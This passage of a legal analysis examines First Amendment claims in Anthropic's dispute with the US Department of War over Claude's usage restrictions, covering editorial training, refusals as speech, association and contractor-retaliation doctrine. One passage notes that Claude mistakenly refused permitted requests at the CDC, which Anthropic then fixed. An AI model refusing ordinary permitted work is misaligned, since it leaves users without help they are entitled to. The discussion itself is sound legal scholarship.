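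Anthropic's training contains some of each. According to a declaration that FIRE quoted, Claude refuses to produce child exploitation material "under any circumstances" because Anthropic has trained it to follow specific constraints. An equally specific rule against mass surveillance would resemble Barrett's example of the candidate. But Anthropic also trains its models to evaluate and revise their own outputs against broad principles, such as respect for privacy and political freedom. Claude may then decline a type of request that nobody at the company ever considered, which makes this training uncomfortably similar to telling an AI tool to remove hateful content.

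Oddly, then, a developer with a crude list of forbidden tasks may have a better constitutional claim than one that tries to teach its model judgement.

FIRE took its comparison with human editors from *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a Ninth Circuit case about California's limits on personalised feeds for children. The judges treated whether a recommendation algorithm is expressive as a question of fact that depends on how the particular algorithm works, and they left most of California's limits in place. A developer making FIRE's argument would therefore need evidence of what its own people decided. A published specification would be good evidence only if it were detailed.

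FIRE also argued that the Department was trying to compel speech. The best modern precedent for this argument would be *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because each site would have been her own custom expression. FIRE called Claude Gov a "bespoke product", which makes it sound similar to those websites.

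But in *303 Creative* both sides had agreed that the websites were expressive, and a wedding website does tell its visitors something about the marriage. It is harder to identify Anthropic's message in the uses FIRE described. In one, the Department has Claude monitor social media for criticism of the government and identify the people who posted it anonymously. The output would be a list of names that nobody at Anthropic would see. In another, Claude picks a target and launches a missile. A developer has excellent reasons to want limits on such uses, but in both cases it would be supplying a capability rather than voicing an opinion.

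The compelled speech argument also has a factual problem, because the Department asked Anthropic for a contract term and never asked it to retrain Claude. The usage policy for the Department's work was purely contractual, so removing the surveillance clause would not have changed the model's weights. FIRE wrote that the Pentagon was demanding that Claude embrace "patriotic" values, but in the post FIRE cited, Hegseth used the phrase "more patriotic" for the service that would replace Claude.

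The D.C. Circuit majority may have unintentionally revived the argument. It held that Anthropic fell within § 4713 partly because the company builds restrictions into Claude through training. If training choices are editorial choices, the government excluded Anthropic partly for its editing, and saying that the dispute was about a contract does not answer that objection. This seems to be the best opportunity to get a court to rule on whether training is expression. Anthropic had not argued the point in its opening brief, whose First Amendment section dealt with its advocacy, negotiating position and refusal.

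### Refusals and the status of model output

Suppose an analyst asks Claude to compile profiles of everyone who attended a protest, and Claude declines. Although the refusal is made of words that may closely resemble the rule on Anthropic's website, it is unclear whether they are anyone's speech in the constitutional sense.

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' messages to him. Judge Anne Conway of the Middle District of Florida refused. She wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count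 as speech. She also cited Barrett's concurrence. The company could have raised the argument again with more evidence, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

Conway did allow the company to rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. This argument is promising for a developer whose customers are members of the public. It does not help Anthropic against the Department, because the user in that dispute is the government, which has no First Amendment right to hear from Claude.

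Two days before *Garcia*, a Georgia state judge treated a chatbot's output more like ordinary speech. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, relying partly on the fault rules that the First Amendment imposes to protect publishers. She did not ask whether those rules apply to text that no person wrote, so the decision is weak evidence of how a court would answer that question.

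The main rulings of 2026 have not decided whether a model's answers are the company's own speech. In March a federal court in California applied First Amendment scrutiny to claims by Elon Musk's AI company in *X.AI v. Bonta*, a case about a California law on disclosing training data. FIRE cited the case to Lin. It shows that an AI company can bring speech claims about what it must publish, but it does not make a model's answers the company's speech. In Anthropic's litigation, neither Lin nor Katsas based a First Amendment ruling on the status of Claude's output.

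A refusal is more plausibly the developer's speech than most model output is. People at Anthropic can decide in advance that Claude will turn down a certain kind of request, and they can publish the reason, whereas nobody there decides what Claude will tell a student about the French Revolution.

The refusals in the court record are poor examples, though. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic began fixing the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention once it learned of them, so it clearly had not meant to tell the agency anything. A court could not sensibly treat a mistaken refusal as the developer's message, and users often cannot tell mistaken refusals from deliberate ones.

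A deliberate refusal raises a different difficulty because it both tells the analyst that Claude will not help and withholds the help. An official who would be just as annoyed if Claude had returned nothing is objecting to the lack of help rather than to what Claude said.

### The clause in the contract

Michael Dorf, a constitutional law professor at Cornell, doubts that refusing to supply something is speech. On his blog, Dorf on Law, he imagines a conservationist company that sells humane traps to the National Park Service on condition that the Service uses them only to relocate animals. The Service then asks for "any lawful use". The company suspects that officials want to kill wolves and coyotes to benefit ranchers, so it refuses, and the government penalises it. Dorf agrees that this is retaliation and that the company acted on principle, but he thinks the government has retaliated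 for conduct, because the company was penalised for refusing to take part in something it considers wrong.

He supports this with the arguments religious objectors have made in court. When Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, and the Little Sisters of the Poor, a Catholic order, objected to providing insurance that covered certain contraceptives, they relied chiefly on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, not on freedom of speech. That statute protects only the exercise of religion. A secular company that cannot, in Amodei's words, "in good conscience" accept a contract term has no equivalent statute.

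Anthropic also cited *Hobby Lobby* (2014), in which the Supreme Court remarked that benefit corporations often pursue "altruistic objectives". The remark supports the view that a company can hold sincere principles. It does not establish that acting on those principles is speech, because the Court was interpreting the religious freedom statute.

Dorf's view fits well with *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). A group of law schools wanted to restrict military recruiters on campus because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress had made universities' federal funding depend on giving the military the same access as other employers. The schools argued that turning recruiters away expressed their disapproval, but all eight participating justices rejected the argument. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that someone who saw a recruiter holding interviews off campus could not know whether the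 school disapproved of the military, its rooms were full, or the recruiter preferred to be elsewhere. The exclusion conveyed a message only because the schools explained it, and if that were enough, people could turn any conduct into speech by talking about it.

A supplier might likewise insist on a surveillance clause because it thinks mass surveillance is wrong, because its product makes too many mistakes, or because its lawyers are worried. Amodei gave the Department both moral and technical reasons, but an outsider could not tell from the clause alone which mattered more.

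It makes little difference that a clause is made of words. Roberts gave the example of a ban on race discrimination in hiring, which would require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" but is still a rule about hiring. Likewise, the Department objected to what the surveillance clause stopped it from doing, and would have objected just as much to different wording with the same effect.

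Anthropic tried to get around this by arguing that, even if its negotiations were conduct, they were as expressive as the flag burning that the Supreme Court protected in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989). This required showing that it meant to communicate something and that its audience understood. Anthropic said that Hegseth's complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Michael's about "marketing" proved that its audience had understood. But both men were reacting to a company that had already explained itself in an essay, an interview and a statement. Under *FAIR*, a court should set those explanations aside when it asks whether the refusal is expressive, which leaves little to show that it is.

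Winning this argument might not help Anthropic much, since the government may restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the message. In *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984), another case Anthropic cited, protesters wanted to sleep in parks near the White House and the Capitol to draw attention to homelessness. The Court assumed that sleeping there was expressive but still upheld the ban on camping.

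Anthropic's Petition Clause argument is stronger but covers less. The clause protects asking the government to change its mind, and Anthropic said it had been trying to persuade the Secretary to adopt its restrictions. A draft term that Amodei emailed to Michael with his reasons was part of that effort. But once the Department had given its final answer, Anthropic's continued refusal to agree was hardly a petition.

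*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) is the strongest precedent for protecting a refusal to deal. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants in 1966 to press for racial equality, and the state's courts held them liable for the merchants' losses. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent elements of the boycott. A company could argue that if people may refuse to buy from businesses to change public policy, it may withhold its product for the same purpose.

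In *Arkansas Times v. Waldrip* (2022), the full Eighth Circuit read *Claiborne* much more narrowly. Arkansas required its contractors either to certify that they were not boycotting Israel or to offer to do the work for at least 20% less. A newspaper that refused to sign lost advertising from a public college. The court held that *Claiborne* protected the speeches and marches that went with the boycott, and that a company's purchasing decisions are not expressive in themselves. The newspaper remained free to criticise Israel. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

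*Waldrip* does not bind either of the courts that heard Anthropic's claims, and several trial judges in other states had earlier ruled that similar laws probably violated the First Amendment. It also reads *Claiborne* rather narrowly, because the merchants' losses in that case came from people not shopping, and the Supreme Court refused to make the boycotters pay for losses caused by nonviolent activity. Even so, in *Waldrip* a full appeals court recently ruled against a contractor that had lost public business for refusing a contract term.

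Anthropic also differs from the Mississippi boycotters because it is a supplier. The Supreme Court considered a boycott by suppliers in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), where lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had stopped taking new cases until the city paid them more. They had a good public argument, since low fees meant worse representation for their clients. The Court nonetheless held that antitrust law could stop them and distinguished *Claiborne* because the lawyers were seeking money for themselves.

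Anthropic's case is more sympathetic than the lawyers' because it was not asking for a higher price and no rule forbade it to refuse. A court could rely on these differences to protect a principled refusal, but it would be going further than *Claiborne* requires.

After Lin's August ruling, EFF wrote that the government "cannot punish a company for having preferences" about unconstitutional uses of its technology. The First Amendment protects having and stating such a preference. But Dorf regards imposing it on a customer as conduct, and most of the precedents support his view.

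Dorf allowed for two exceptions, one of which is the *303 Creative* argument about custom expression. He noted that language models, unlike animal traps, are "in a sense built out of expression", including Claude's constitution. He wrote that Anthropic's complaint did not make this argument and that he did not know enough about the technology to predict whether it would succeed.

Dorf's other exception is that, even if the refusal was not speech, officials may have punished the company for what it said elsewhere. He thought they came close to admitting this with the words "WOKE COMPANY" and "virtue-signaling." Lin accepted essentially this claim.

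*Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016) suggests that the exception about motive could protect even a developer that said nothing. A New Jersey police officer picked up a campaign sign for his bedridden mother, and his superiors demoted him because they wrongly believed he was supporting the candidate. The Supreme Court allowed him to sue because it judged the demotion by his superiors' motive. If officials mistook a developer's silent refusal for a political statement and punished it for its supposed ideology, the developer could make a similar argument. It would need good evidence of their motive, and complaints only about the contract would not provide it.

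### Expressive association

A developer might instead argue that the government was forcing it into a relationship that would undermine its message. The Constitution protects people who join together to express something, and two Supreme Court decisions set out most of the law on this protection.

In *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* (1984), the Court allowed Minnesota to make the Jaycees, a young men's civic organisation, admit women as full members. It held that a state may limit expressive association to serve a compelling interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, if significantly less restrictive means would not work. It also found no reason to think that female members would change what the Jaycees had to say. In *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000), the Court held by five votes to four that the Scouts could dismiss a gay assistant scoutmaster despite New Jersey's anti-discrimination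 law. A court applying these decisions asks three things:

1. Does the group engage in some form of expression, whether public or private?
2. Would the forced tie significantly impair its ability to express its views?
3. Is the government's interest strong enough to justify the burden?

Anthropic could easily show that it engages in expression. *Dale* does not require a group to exist in order to spread a message. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public benefit named in its charter. It has also said that dropping the two restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The justices in *Dale* deferred to the Scouts' own account of their message and what would impair it, so a judge could not lightly dismiss Anthropic's.

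Anthropic would find it much harder to show that the Department's demand impaired its message. The law schools in *FAIR* also made an association argument, and the Court replied that recruiters were outsiders who came to campus for the limited purpose of hiring students, not to become members. The Scouts, by contrast, would have had to keep Dale as a leader of boys. As a customer, the Department was at least as much of an outsider as a recruiter, since it would not have set Anthropic's policies, chosen its staff or spoken on its behalf.

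Anthropic could also have kept condemning mass surveillance while selling a model that the Department was free to use for it. That would have made the company look hypocritical and its campaigning less persuasive. But a law school that hosted recruiters while denouncing military policy was in the same awkward position, and the Court did not count the awkwardness as a constitutional injury.

Anthropic also could not say that the military was an unsuitable partner, because it had willingly served defence agencies and objected to only two uses of its product. *Dale* is about who belongs to a group, not what a buyer does with its purchase.

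The relationship is also commercial, which weakens the claim. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, concurring in *Roberts*, wrote that the Constitution gives only minimal protection to commercial association and does not guarantee a business the right to choose its customers or suppliers free of state control. Her opinion does not bind other courts, but treating commercial association differently is sensible. Even if Anthropic's founding purpose is sincere, the relationship is still a sale. If a statement of purpose changed that, any company could exempt its contracts from regulation by adding a principle to its charter.

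Hegseth's order to contractors interfered more directly with association in the everyday sense. But it too concerned commercial relationships, and Anthropic could challenge it without a theory of expressive association.

Anthropic does not seem to have pleaded an association claim. Clearinghouse lists the five counts of the California complaint as two under the Administrative Procedure Act, one for First Amendment retaliation, one for executive action beyond legal authority and one for due process. Lawfare described the counts slightly differently, with two about retaliation for the company's viewpoints, but also listed none for association. In Washington, Anthropic's opening brief relied on speech, expressive conduct and petition, and cited neither *Roberts* nor *Dale*. The database labels its entry for the D.C. Circuit case "Freedom of speech/association", but that is not the company's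 description of its claims. FIRE came closest to the argument, writing in one sentence based on *Moody* that the government may not make a business associate with speakers and messages it would rather exclude.

Leaving out the association argument was probably wise, because raising it would have invited the judges to study *FAIR* closely. The government could then have used that decision against Anthropic's argument that its refusal was expressive.

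## What the government may do as a buyer

Unlike a private company, a government agency generally cannot drop a supplier for criticising it in the press, even if the contract lets the agency end the relationship without giving a reason. But courts allow an agency more freedom when it buys than when it regulates the public. Two 1996 Supreme Court decisions, one about trash collection and the other about towing, largely determine how much more. In each, a supplier said that officials had dropped it for political reasons.

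### The trash hauler and the towing firm

Keen Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, under a contract that the county could end at will. He was also an outspoken critic of the county's three commissioners. The opinion in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, as reproduced by FindLaw, describes letters and editorials in which he attacked landfill fees and alleged that the board was wasting public money. He accused the commissioners of breaking the state's open meetings law, and they later signed a consent decree that vindicated him. He also ran for a seat on the board and lost. In 1991 the commissioners voted 2–1 to end his contract, after an attempt the year before had failed on a technicality.

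The county argued that the First Amendment protects public employees, but not independent contractors, from retaliation for their speech. Umbehr wanted more protection than employees get. He said a government that punishes a contractor's political speech should have to prove its action was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test the government rarely passes. The U.S. Department of Justice supported him in its brief, arguing that the Constitution barred the county from ending the contract in retaliation for his speech and that the more lenient test for employees did not apply.

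The Court held, by seven votes to two, that contractors have First Amendment protection, and that courts should measure it with the balancing test they already used for government employees, adjusted for the government's interests as a buyer. It sent the case back for a decision on whether the commissioners had retaliated.

*O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, decided the same day, concerned a supplier that refused to give political support. The police in Northlake, Illinois, kept a list of towing companies and called them in turn. O'Hare had been on the list since 1965, and the mayor had told its owner, John Gratzianna, that he was pleased with the work. When the mayor's re-election campaign asked Gratzianna for a contribution, he refused and put up the opponent's posters at his business. The city then took O'Hare off the list. The Court held that these allegations, if true, amounted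 to a First Amendment violation.

*O'Hare* helps a developer less than it might seem to. In both disputes, officials demanded something, and the company refused and lost the work. But Northlake demanded political support, which had nothing to do with towing cars. If it had dropped O'Hare for refusing to tow at night, Gratzianna would have had no case. The Department of War's demand was closer to that example, because it concerned what the Department could do with the product it was buying.

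The decision could also help a developer whose contract was ended solely because of its political affiliation. In such cases, according to FindLaw's text of the opinion, courts ask only whether the affiliation is a reasonable requirement for the job, without any balancing. President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and a company does not need to share the President's politics to supply a language model. But to bring a claim based on affiliation, Anthropic would have to explain why Hegseth offered to keep working with it if it signed. The Court also said that balancing is inevitable when a case mixes affiliation with particular statements, as Anthropic's does.

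Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented in both cases. He thought detailed procurement laws could deal with favouritism better than a constitutional rule. He also pointed out that a contractor is usually a corporation that rarely depends on one contract, whereas a public employee who is fired loses a livelihood. Anthropic largely fits this description, since an agreement worth up to $200 million is a small part of its business. But the majority refused to make the right depend on how badly a supplier needs the money. It also rejected an earlier appeals court's suggestion that contractors are "political hermaphrodites" who protect themselves by staying friendly with both parties. Some AI companies may well do that, but under *O'Hare* officials cannot use this to justify punishing a company that doesn't.

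### How the balancing works

The test is named after Marvin Pickering, an Illinois teacher whose school board dismissed him for writing a letter to a local newspaper that criticised how the board raised money and how much it spent on athletics. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1968. It weighed his interest in commenting on public matters against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently, and found that the letter had done the schools no real harm.

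The test for a contractor has four steps. The contractor has to prove the first two, and the government can win by proving either of the other two.

1. The contractor spoke on a matter of public concern.
2. The speech was a substantial or motivating factor in something harmful that the government did to the contractor.
3. The government's legitimate interests as a buyer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking.
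4. The government would have done the same thing if the contractor had said nothing.

The first step keeps private grievances out of court. In *Connick v. Myers* (1983), a New Orleans prosecutor who objected to a transfer circulated a questionnaire about office morale and the trustworthiness of her supervisors. The Court treated most of the questionnaire as a workplace grievance. The same reasoning would exclude a developer's complaint about payment dates but not its objection to the surveillance of Americans.

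The Court said in *Umbehr* that a contractor must show more to prove motive than that he criticised officials before they ended his contract. An interview followed by a cancellation would therefore not be enough, and a developer needs evidence like the passage about the press in Michael's memorandum.

The third step makes *Pickering* balancing easier on the government than the ordinary retaliation test. Officials can win even if they admit that they acted because of the speech. Suppose the Army hires an advertising firm to run a recruitment campaign, and the firm's director tells a newspaper that young people should not enlist. The Army can end the contract over the interview, because the interview damages the work the Army is paying for.

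The damage that a developer's criticism does to the Department is harder to identify. An essay on autonomous weapons does not make Claude worse at summarising intelligence reports. The Department says the criticism destroyed its trust in the company. The county in *Umbehr* similarly argued that a government has a greater need to trust its contractors because it cannot supervise their daily work. This argument is stronger for the Department than it was for the county, because nobody can fully inspect a language model, while anyone can see whether a hauler has collected the trash. The Court accepted that the county's point had some force and said that the balancing test could accommodate it. It did not say that distrust was enough by itself. Such a rule would protect few critics, because most officials distrust people who attack them in the press.

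Courts also defer to officials' reasonable view of the facts, even when it turns out to be wrong. In *Waters v. Churchill* (1994), a public hospital fired a nurse over a conversation, and the two sides disagreed about what she had said. The main opinion held that the hospital could act on what it reasonably believed after investigating. This helps a department that makes an honest mistake about how a model works. It probably would not excuse Michael's mistake about Anthropic's access to Claude, because he could easily have checked with the Department's own staff or the company.

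For the same-decision defence, the government needs to show only that it would more likely than not have acted anyway. But under *Umbehr*, this depends on the officials' "knowledge, perceptions, and policies at the time". Amodei's leaked memorandum to his staff therefore does little to support the defence, because it came out too late to influence Hegseth. Facts that officials learn later may still limit what a contractor can recover.

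The policies that existed at the time are far more useful to the government. If the Department had simply declined to renew Anthropic's agreement and cited Hegseth's general order of 9 January on "any lawful use" language, its defence would probably have succeeded.

In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their job. This has not yet been a problem for developers, but it could become one if courts applied the rule to contractors. The government could then argue that a developer paid to advise the Department on its models is only doing its job when it warns that a model is too unreliable to select targets. If the argument succeeded, the warning would lose its protection, although a newspaper article by the engineer who gave it might still be protected. The argument fits Amodei's emails less well,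 because he was negotiating the terms of future work rather than carrying out a task under the contract.

Federal contractors also have weaker remedies than Umbehr did. He sued under a civil rights statute that allows damages claims against local officials but not federal ones. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation. A developer can ask a court to declare a federal sanction unlawful and block it, as Anthropic did, but it cannot expect to recover damages under the First Amendment for customers it lost in the meantime. An early injunction is therefore very valuable. Anthropic got one within a month, and a smaller company might not have survived a longer wait.

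### Bidders with no existing contract

The Court limited its decision in *Umbehr* to existing commercial relationships. It left open whether a first-time bidder can sue when officials reject a bid because of the bidder's speech.

Appeals courts disagree about whether a business needs an existing relationship with the government to bring a retaliation claim. In *McClintock v. Eichelberger* (1999), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against a businessman who said that officials had stopped giving him work for political reasons. He had done jobs for them before, but the court declined to extend the 1996 decisions to someone with no continuing relationship. In *Oscar Renda Contracting v. City of Lubbock* (2006), a construction company said that the Texas city had rejected its bid, which was the lowest, because the company had sued another public body.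 The Fifth Circuit held that a bidder can bring such a claim even if it has never worked for the government concerned.

The Ninth Circuit, whose law governs the California case, tends to protect government contractors against retaliation for their speech. In *Alpha Energy Savers v. Hansen* (2004), an Oregon county stopped awarding contracts to an energy consulting firm after its owner gave evidence for a former colleague in a discrimination dispute with the county. The court allowed the firm's claim to go ahead. In *Riley's American Heritage Farms v. Elsasser* (2022), a California school district stopped sending pupils on field trips to a farm that staged scenes from colonial history, because parents had complained about its owner's political posts on Twitter. The court applied *Pickering* balancing and allowed the farm to challenge the district's continuing refusal to book visits.

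Lin's August order cites *Alpha* as a case about a refusal to award contracts, and *Riley's* as one about a cancelled contract and a policy of not patronising a business. Both plaintiffs had done business with the government before. The two decisions protect an established supplier that officials refuse new work, but they less clearly protect a start-up that has published a strict usage policy, criticised the Pentagon and then bid for its first contract.

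The Fifth Circuit probably has the stronger position. Officials who reject the best bid to punish a critic discourage criticism just as much as officials who cancel a contract. In 1996 the Court also refused to let First Amendment rights depend on whether a state called someone an employee or a contractor, and a distinction between incumbents and newcomers seems little better. The arguments for treating such a start-up differently from an existing contractor are that officials have taken nothing away from it, and that every competition produces disappointed bidders, many of whom will have criticised somebody in government. Even in the Fifth Circuit, a new bidder will usually find it harder to prove motive, because it has no record of good relations to contrast with its treatment after it spoke.

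Anthropic did not have this problem, since it was at least as established a supplier as Umbehr.

### Where buying ends and governing begins

All this assumes that the government acted as a buyer. In *Umbehr* the Court said that if the county had used its sovereign power against Umbehr as a citizen, it would have had to meet the strict test he wanted. Sovereign power is the power a government has as a government, such as to tax, license, prosecute or prohibit, while contractual power is roughly what any large customer has.

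A government can also use its purchasing to regulate companies. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly violated federal labour law. The state said that it was only choosing its suppliers. The Supreme Court held that it was regulating them, because the rule punished conduct unrelated to how they performed their contracts with the state. *Gould* did not concern speech, but it seems sensible to ask in the AI cases whether a measure affects what the government gets for its money or how the supplier behaves elsewhere.

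Judge Lin gave three reasons for holding that the measures against Anthropic were sovereign acts, to which *Pickering* balancing did not apply. The government had permanently barred the company from contracting with any federal agency. Hegseth had ordered what she called a "secondary boycott", which on its face reached far beyond the government's own supply chain. And officials had publicly labelled the company an adversary to make an example of it. Lin reasoned that a public example works by deterring others, in this case probably other AI companies and defence contractors, and that a customer does not regulate the behaviour of a whole industry.

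The second reason is easily the best. The Department may tell a contractor not to use Claude in a missile guidance system that the Department is paying for. But an ordinary customer has no power to forbid a parts manufacturer to use Claude in its payroll office, and no interest in doing so. Hegseth's order imposed such a ban, and he relied on the authority of his office to issue it.

The ban across all agencies is more debatable. A large company can tell every subsidiary to stop buying from a supplier, so the ban could be seen as an ordinary buyer's decision. But the President did not ask whether each agency had a reason to stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Treasury buy different things for different purposes, and neither had complained about the two restrictions. A permanent bar also differs from a decision not to buy, because it prevents the company from competing even for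 work where the disputed term would not matter.

Lin's reason about making an example of Anthropic is too broad. A county that fires a whistleblower may also want to frighten its other employees, and courts still apply *Pickering* to the firing. If an intention to deter others made a purchasing decision a sovereign act, most serious retaliation against contractors would fall outside the balancing test that *Umbehr* requires. That intention is more useful as evidence of motive than as a way to tell a buyer from a sovereign.

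Lin did not have to decide whether any of the three reasons would be enough alone, partly because of what the government conceded. At the July hearing, which Parloff (2026) live-blogged in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's lawyer accepted that *Pickering* does not cover actions that go beyond keeping or ending a contract, and that the court should view the challenged measures together. The second concession hurt the government's case because the § 3252 designation, which excluded Anthropic from procurements for national security systems, looks much more like a buyer's decision when considered alone. Once Lin considered it together with the two directives, the order to contractors affected how she saw all three.

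In Washington, Judge Katsas decided the speech claim on causation, so he did not need to weigh competing interests. But he added, in a passage Reason reproduced, that the First Amendment "did not require the Department to continue a contractual relationship" it considered a security risk. That reasoning treats the Department as a buyer, and it fits an exclusion from one department's supply chain far better than it would have fit the two directives.

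### Why Lin thought the government would lose anyway

Lin also applied *Pickering* in case a higher court disagreed with her. Her earlier findings on public concern and motive covered Anthropic's part of the test, so she had only the government's interests left to consider. The government's lawyers relied on national security. They argued that the Department had lost trust in Anthropic and therefore saw a substantial risk that the company would interfere with military operations.

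She rejected this because the measures went far beyond the risk, reaching contractors' unrelated business and agencies with no role in national security. She added that the government had undermined its own account by threatening to treat Claude as essential and by continuing to negotiate. In her view, no reasonable factfinder could call the measures a "reasonable and effective" way to protect the government's claimed interest.

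The argument about breadth is convincing for the two directives but much less so for the designation, which did not apply to the civilian agencies or to contractors' private business. For the designation, Lin had to rely on the Department's mistakes about the technology and its inconsistent behaviour. Thayer complained that her ruling gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a vendor of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. A court that took the deference in *Umbehr* seriously might agree with him that a department can reasonably avoid such a vendor.

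But Thayer's uncertainty comes from the contract term, not from anything Anthropic said about it. If the government's interest is in avoiding that uncertainty, it would have the same interest when dealing with a developer that had refused without commenting publicly. That interest therefore supports the same-decision defence better than it supports the view that officials may penalise a supplier's criticism. To win at the balancing step, the government would have to explain how the essay, the interview and the public statement harmed military operations. It has identified very little harm beyond its own loss of trust.

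### The law firms and their clients

The order to contractors had a precedent. In 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against several large law firms because of the clients and causes they had represented and the lawyers they had employed. States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a case summary by a legal advocacy group, says that the orders were meant to strip the firms' lawyers of security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and cancel the firms' government contracts. Some firms made deals with the administration to avoid the sanctions, but Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued.

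The part of the orders most relevant to an AI developer concerns clients. According to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*, government contractors would have had to disclose whether they had hired the firms. The order against Perkins Coie covered all of a contractor's business with the firm, even if it was unrelated to the government contract. It also directed agencies to end contracts on which the firm had worked, where the law allowed. A defence manufacturer that used Perkins Coie for a property dispute would have had to tell the Pentagon, and would easily have seen that hiring another firm was safer.

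Hegseth's order was similar but more direct. He told contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic, whereas the President had required them to report their dealings with a disfavoured company and left them to infer that they should stop. In both cases the government used its own contracts to deprive the company of private customers.

All four firms won in the district courts, where four different judges permanently blocked the orders. The firms had an easier case than Anthropic on motive, because they had not refused any contract term and the President's orders openly cited whom they had represented and employed. The government also had little basis for claiming to be a dissatisfied buyer, because it objected mostly to work the firms had done for other people. The rulings therefore support Anthropic's challenge to the order to contractors, but they offer almost no guidance on whether an agency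 may drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes.

The Justice Department moved to drop the law firm appeals on 2 March 2026, three days after the posts against Anthropic, but reversed that decision the next day. It went ahead with its filings on 6 March, according to Law360's *Wilmer Cutler Pickering Hale and Dorr LLP v. Executive Office*. Brown (2026), in *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*, reported that the D.C. Circuit had combined the four cases and scheduled argument for 14 May. By the middle of that month, the court had not ruled.

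The government's strongest argument on appeal concerns security clearances. Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal* reported that the government's lawyer would defend revoking them as an exercise of the President's constitutional authority. Courts have long been reluctant to second-guess decisions about who may see classified information. But winning on clearances would not necessarily save the rule about clients, since a manufacturer's choice of lawyer for a property dispute has nothing to do with classified information. A court could treat the measures against an AI developer the same way, deferring to the Department about its own classified systems while protecting the developer's private customers.

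### From a lost bid to a general ban

The strength of a developer's claim depends on what the developer said and how far the government went. The table shows four increasingly severe government responses to one developer's refusal of the "all lawful uses" term.

| What the developer does | What the government does | Closest precedent | Strength of the speech claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses quietly | Rejects its bid | *McClintock* and *Oscar Renda*, which conflict on new bidders | Very weak |
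| Refuses and criticises the demand in public | Lets its contract end | *Umbehr* | Real, but usually a loser |
| Refuses and criticises the demand in public | Bans it from one department's supply chain | The § 4713 exclusion | Close |
| Refuses and criticises the demand in public | Bans it from every agency and orders contractors to cut ties | Lin's ruling and the law firm cases | Strong |

A bidder that quietly refuses a contract term has a very weak retaliation claim, because it said nothing in public and the refusal itself is probably not expression. If it explained its reasons privately, the explanation would be protected speech under Lin's August ruling, but the bidder would still have to show that officials rejected the bid because of the explanation. Officials would respond that they rejected the bid because it lacked the required term. A bidder that had never worked for the government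 would also have to sue in a circuit that lets new bidders bring such claims. The quiet bidder's best hope would be to challenge the requirement itself as an unlawful condition on bidding.

A developer that criticises the demand and then loses its existing contract is in roughly Umbehr's position. Its speech is on a matter of public concern, and officials may not end the contract to punish it. But a department whose written rules require the term in every AI contract can raise the same-decision defence, arguing, usually correctly, that it would have let any contract without the term end. The developer could still win if it found that the department had renewed the contract of another company that refused the term but did not criticise it publicly. An email from an official saying that the developer's criticism prompted the decision would also help, though the department could respond by proving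 that the written rule would have ended the contract anyway.

A ban from one department's supply chain is harder for the government to explain. Officials who object only to the missing term can decline contracts that lack it, and they have no obvious reason to refuse the developer's product for work that could never involve surveillance or weapons. The ban would be especially suspicious if it continued after the developer had offered to sign. But a department may reasonably want to keep a model out of its contractors' systems too, and that is still recognisably a decision about what it buys. A court would probably apply *Pickering* and defer to the department on the technical risk. Lin and Katsas disagreed about bans of this kind, so the result for a second developer will probably depend on what the officials in its case wrote down. Katsas's ruling rests on his reading of Anthropic's record,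 so a developer with clearer evidence that officials were reacting to its speech could still win.

When the ban extends to every agency and to contractors' private business, the government can no longer plausibly claim to be acting as a buyer. It loses the benefit of *Pickering*, and if it acted because of the speech, it has to justify a punishment. The same-decision defence also becomes much harder to prove. A rule that contracts must include a term explains why the Department would stop buying from a company that refused the term without speaking publicly, but not why it would try to take away that company's other customers.

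The developer would still have to prove that its speech was one of the reasons for the ban. If a company refused without comment and received the same treatment, the abuse of power might be even more obvious. But that company would do better to rely on due process and the limits of the Secretary's statutory authority, unless officials had mistaken its refusal for a political statement.

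## What the government may demand in advance or compel

Retaliation law protects a developer that officials punish for its speech, but it does little against a rule that an agency writes in advance and applies to every supplier. A developer that loses work under such a rule can seldom prove that its speech was the reason, because a rival that said nothing would have lost the work too. Its better option is to challenge the rule itself.

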